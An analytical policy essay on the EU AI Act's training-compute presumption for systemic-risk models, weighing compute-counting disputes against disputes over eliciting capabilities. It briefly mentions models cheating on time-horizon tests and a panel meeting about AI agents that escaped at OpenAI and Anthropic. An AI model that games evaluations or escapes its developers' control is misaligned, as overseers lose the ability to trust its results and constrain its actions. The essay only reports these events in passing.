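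| SB 1047, June 2024 text | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Developer's own tests, or comparison with a safe model | Developer to certify; state probably to prove the certificate unreasonable | "Reasonable assurance" | End when the developer certifies | Never became law |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | None | Nobody | None | Continue | Nothing to rebut |
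| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of better elicitation | Tests of versions without safety training | Anthropic's staff | Dangerous ability unlikely "absent surprising advances" | Stronger safeguards if staff can't make the case | Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4 |
| US merger law | Market concentration | Anything showing that market shares mislead | Firms produce evidence; government must persuade | "Appreciable danger" to competition | Firms can sometimes merge before the case ends | Decades of court cases |
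| MIRI treaty draft | More than 10^24 FLOP | None from tests; exceptions by purpose | Applicant | US and Chinese agreement | Run can't start | Only a proposal |
| New START, converted weapons | Type of bomber or launch tube | Physical conversion | Government that converted them | None agreed | United States left them out of its total | Russia disputed 97 conversions, apparently without a settlement |

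Only the Digital Markets Act and US merger law have a substantial public record of rebuttals, and neither relies on tests whose results depend on the tester's effort. For AI, the evidence supports only a judgement about which disputes a presumption prevents, leaves in place or creates.

### Disputes that a presumption prevents

Disputes over elicitation matter only if better or worse testing could change the legal result. No choice of test harness would make Llama 3.1 405B one of the best models of 2026 or make GPT-6 Astra obsolete. If tests alone brought a model into scope, Astra's developer would have to file results and the regulator would have to check them before any duty applied. Under a presumption based on training compute, the duties would apply without agreement on Astra's score.

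Most designations under the Digital Markets Act never led to a court case, which gives some support to the idea that clear cases cause few disputes. The absence of known rebuttals under the AI Act is weaker evidence, because a successful rebuttal might never become public.

A presumption also avoids arguments about tests that nobody can run yet, because an EU developer may have to notify the Commission before training starts.

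How much the EU gains from this early start is uncertain. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model gives this reading some support, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission takes the broader view that a model's lifecycle starts with the main pre-training run and that the developer must assess risks throughout. If Huijts is right, a developer might owe the Commission little more than a notification until release, and by then it would have test results. The Commission still wouldn't have to accept those results before the duties applied.

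### Disputes that remain

A presumption decides who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't make a model's capabilities easier to measure. OpenAI and a regulator could still disagree about whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is nearer 11 hours or 270 hours. They would argue about how to treat cheating, which harness to use and how many attempts to allow, just as they would without a compute threshold.

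The parties might also argue about who is fit to run the test. The European Commission accepts that the supply of outside evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent at first. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office held on the subject. An agreed standard for evaluators would make it harder to rely on a careless test, but it would not settle a disagreement between two competent teams that used different harnesses.

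### What counts as training compute

A compute threshold replaces some arguments about test scores with arguments about how to count compute. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission says developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. The table applies these rules to an invented model called Redshank.

| Use of compute | Does it count? | Redshank's compute (FLOP) |
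|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating private synthetic data (training examples that a model writes) | Yes, including discarded examples | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 0.8 × 10^24 |
| Training a reward model, which scores Redshank's answers during fine-tuning | No | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | 0.3 × 10^24 |
| Training a larger model whose outputs Redshank learned from | No | 20 × 10^24 |

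The first three rows add up to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, so Redshank is just above the threshold. Small changes in the rules or the facts would put it below.

The Commission counts the compute used to generate all of a developer's synthetic data, including discarded examples, because the developer had to generate the bad examples to find the good ones. If Redshank's developer kept only a tenth of its synthetic data and the Commission counted only that tenth, the total would be 8.1 × 10^24. But the Commission excludes compute for synthetic data that is publicly accessible, which developers may be unable to tell apart from other public data. If Redshank's developer published its synthetic dataset, the total would apparently fall to 7.8 × 10^24, with no change to the model.

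The annex also excludes failed synthetic data experiments whose results the developer discards. Redshank's developer might say that it produced its data in three equal batches, two of which were failed experiments, which would reduce the total to 8.8 × 10^24. The Commission could reply that the two batches were simply discarded data. Settling this would require knowing what the company meant to do with each batch when it generated it.

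Developers have objected to counting synthetic data at all. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* argues that the final training mix is unlikely to include a whole synthetic dataset and that nobody can isolate the compute used to generate the part that is included. Counting the compute for discarded examples too avoids having to isolate it, but the developer must still work out which data-generation runs belong to which model.

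Even a developer that agrees with every rule can get a different total. The Commission accepts any method whose result is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It would therefore accept an honest estimate of 8.4 × 10^24 for Redshank, although the true total is above the threshold.

One of the Commission's two suggested methods multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days at 50% utilisation and 9.0 × 10^24 at 35%. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, but a developer could have good records showing a lower figure.

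Outside records could check part of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that cloud companies already record how many chip-hours customers use and on which chips, though each company sees only its own customers, and none can see a developer's private data centre. The records also wouldn't show whether the chips were generating training data or running a failed experiment. The AI Office would need the developer's internal logs for that. It can demand documents, and according to Mondaq, a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

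Disputes over synthetic data and the margin of error affect only models near the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would remain far above it however those disputes were resolved.

### Training methods that keep the total low

Developers can also reduce the actual amount of training compute without losing much capability. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much compute several methods save, but they warn that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure these savings.

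In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, enlarges it and continues training. This saves 20–76% of the compute. At 76%, a model that would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch would need only 9.6 × 10^24. The Commission counts the compute used to train the small model, but the total could still be below 10^25.

Heavy use of inference can replace even more training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of inference compute usually cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. This makes each answer very expensive, which limits commercial use, but someone who needs only a few answers to carry out an attack might still pay.

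Distillation is the easiest method to fit into the EU's rules. The developer must count the compute used to generate private outputs from the larger model, but not the compute used to train that model. If Redshank's developer had instead started from the larger model's weights, it would have to count all of that model's training compute. The two methods can therefore give totals that differ several-fold.

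If regulators adjusted for the tenfold saving that Pistillo and Villalobos estimate for reused models, a distilled model trained with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP could count as 1.5 × 10^25. Its developer would reply that distillation had cut the compute needed only threefold, for an adjusted total of 4.5 × 10^24. The natural way to find out is to compare the model's performance with that of models trained from scratch, which depends on elicitation. Adjusting compute counts to follow capability more closely therefore brings back more of the disputes that counting compute was supposed to avoid.

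### Companies that modify someone else's model

The EU's one-third rule, which decides when a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it, creates its own counting problems. If the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that a modification above the cut-off also has high-impact capabilities. The cut-off is a fraction of the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute.

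A company modifying a model may not know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't estimate the figure either, and the model has systemic risk, the company becomes responsible once its changes use a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For Llama 3.1 405B, whose compute anyone can work out from figures Meta published, the cut-off is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If Meta had kept those figures secret, companies adapting Llama might have become responsible after using about a quarter as much compute.

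Just below the systemic-risk threshold, the rule seems to treat a model's developer more strictly than a company that modifies the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train. If that estimate is right, DeepSeek would have to notify the Commission after using another 3 × 10^23 on further training. Another company could download the model and train it with 3 × 10^24 more, ten times as much, without reaching a third of the original compute. The total would be about 1.3 × 10^25, yet apparently neither company would have to notify the Commission. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the modification had significantly changed the model's capabilities.

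An earlier draft of the guidelines would have dealt with this by adding the original model's training compute to the modifier's. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* objected that a trivial change could then make a small company responsible for a model with systemic risk, and that companies might avoid small safety improvements to stay below the threshold. Both objections are fair, but dropping the rule left no one clearly responsible for large modifications that use just under a third of the original compute.

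The final version of SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning starts to raise general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, when it reaches 14.4% of the original compute. They recommended that the US count fine-tuning compute towards the reporting threshold once it exceeded 15% of the original. The EU's one-third cut-off is more than twice as high, but it has a different purpose: it determines who is responsible for a model.

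### The level of the threshold

Governments and companies have argued about the threshold number since before the rules applied. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, reported that the French government wanted the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators by 2 August 2025, when the duties began. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that by July Germany was also pressing for a higher threshold, and that both governments wanted to reduce the burden on their own companies.

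France's most prominent AI developer is Mistral, and Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Even a small increase in the threshold would remove the presumption from that model, while the leading American models would stay well above it. The French argument could still be sound, since Mistral Large is far behind the best models of 2026. But a government that supports a sound technical argument for commercial reasons would be less likely to support lowering the threshold if better algorithms justified it.

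Others wanted a higher or different threshold for other reasons. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 FLOP, and so did *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. Bertuzzi reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets developers contest the presumption when they notify the Commission, so a new mechanism would presumably have to be easier to use or stay open for longer. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticised compute thresholds as a departure from the Act's original technologically neutral approach.

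The Commission has been slow to commit to a new threshold. In July 2025 it planned to tell member states about its intentions on 18 September. Reports of its priorities for 2026 seemed to conflict. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document had given low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), about the same document, listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities.

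Both reports could be accurate, because the threshold creates the presumption above 10^25 FLOP, while the designation criteria matter mostly below it. Despite the review, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update in April 2026, and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

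The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, lists the panel's first areas of work, which include evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control but not the threshold. The Commission did not appear to have adopted a new threshold by early December.

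The Commission has moved faster when the law allowed it to. It consulted on its guidelines in April and May 2025 and changed their compute threshold for general-purpose models before publishing them in July. It made the change after deciding that some of its reference models, which non-commercial groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative. That threshold is only in the guidelines, so the Commission could change it without a delegated act.

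Arguing about the threshold's level can be more productive than arguing about many single models. One decision to raise it could remove dozens of obsolete models from the category, and a mistake in testing any one of them would hardly affect the result. But a higher threshold would also leave a larger number of capable models for the Commission to designate, and the Commission would be no better equipped to do so while the designation criteria stayed a low priority.

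### Capable models below the threshold

Below the threshold, the Commission has to justify designating a model, so the developer can leave the testing to the Commission. The Commission must then find the right model, get access to it and elicit its full capabilities. If the developer's answers to a formal request are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq.

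Choosing which models to test is hard because few models below the threshold will be highly capable. Suppose 200 general-purpose models are below the threshold and ten of them match the best models. A cheap test that flags half of the capable models and 5% of the others would flag, on average, five capable models and 9.5 others, so about two-thirds of the flagged models would be false alarms. Even if the test flagged 95% of the capable models, half of the flagged models would be false alarms, so the Commission would need further tests before it could designate any of them.

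A developer could also dispute a high score by arguing that the Commission had tried too hard to elicit it. If the Commission fine-tuned a model on hacking tasks, the developer could say that this had taught the model a new skill rather than revealed an existing one. If the Commission built an elaborate harness, the developer could object that no customer or attacker would use it, or that the leading models had not been given the same help. Developers would usually raise such objections about models below the threshold, while the Commission's usual complaint about models above it would be under-elicitation.

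The same evidence can lead to opposite results. Suppose two models have equally ambiguous test scores, and their developers report training totals of 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The second model stays in the category because its developer can't show that it lacks high-impact capabilities, while the first stays out because the Commission can't show that it has them. If each total has a 30% margin of error, the first model might have used more compute than the second.

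The scientific panel can help by alerting the Commission to models it has missed. The European Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, and by late November they had held two regular meetings and a special one about the escaped AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their planned work on evaluations would help with designation, but they have devoted some of their early attention to incidents at companies already known to be at the frontier.

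### Whether moving the disputes is a gain

Disputes about compute are easier to settle than disputes about what a model can do, because a training run has a definite number of operations. A factor-of-two error would be large for a careful estimate of compute, whereas METR's three ways of scoring the same test runs gave results that differed by a factor of more than 20.

Rulings on compute also carry over from one model to the next. Once the Commission has decided that reward models don't count toward the compute threshold, every developer can rely on that decision. But a ruling that one harness was too weak for one model may be of little use a year later, when both have changed.

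Deception about training compute is also easier to punish than half-hearted testing. A developer that leaves out part of a training run has given the Commission a false figure, whereas one that tests its model half-heartedly may have reported every score accurately, and the Commission would have to prove that it should have tried harder. Trading disputes over elicitation for disputes over compute is therefore probably worthwhile for the largest developers, whose best models are usually so far above the threshold that the details of the count don't matter.

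Disputes over compute are easier to settle partly because compute is less directly related to the risks the law is meant to address. An accurate compute total doesn't show whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Developers can also change how they train in response to the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that it gives companies a reason to optimise models to fall below it without making them less dangerous. When a capable model falls below the threshold this way, the developer no longer has to answer for its tests, and the Commission must do the testing instead.

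The gain therefore depends on how many capable models are above the threshold. Suppose there are 20 capable models in a given year and the AI Office can thoroughly test four models below the threshold. If 18 are above it, the Office can test the other two and still have room for two false alarms. If distillation and better algorithms leave only ten above it, at least six capable models will go untested, even if the Office tests no harmless ones.
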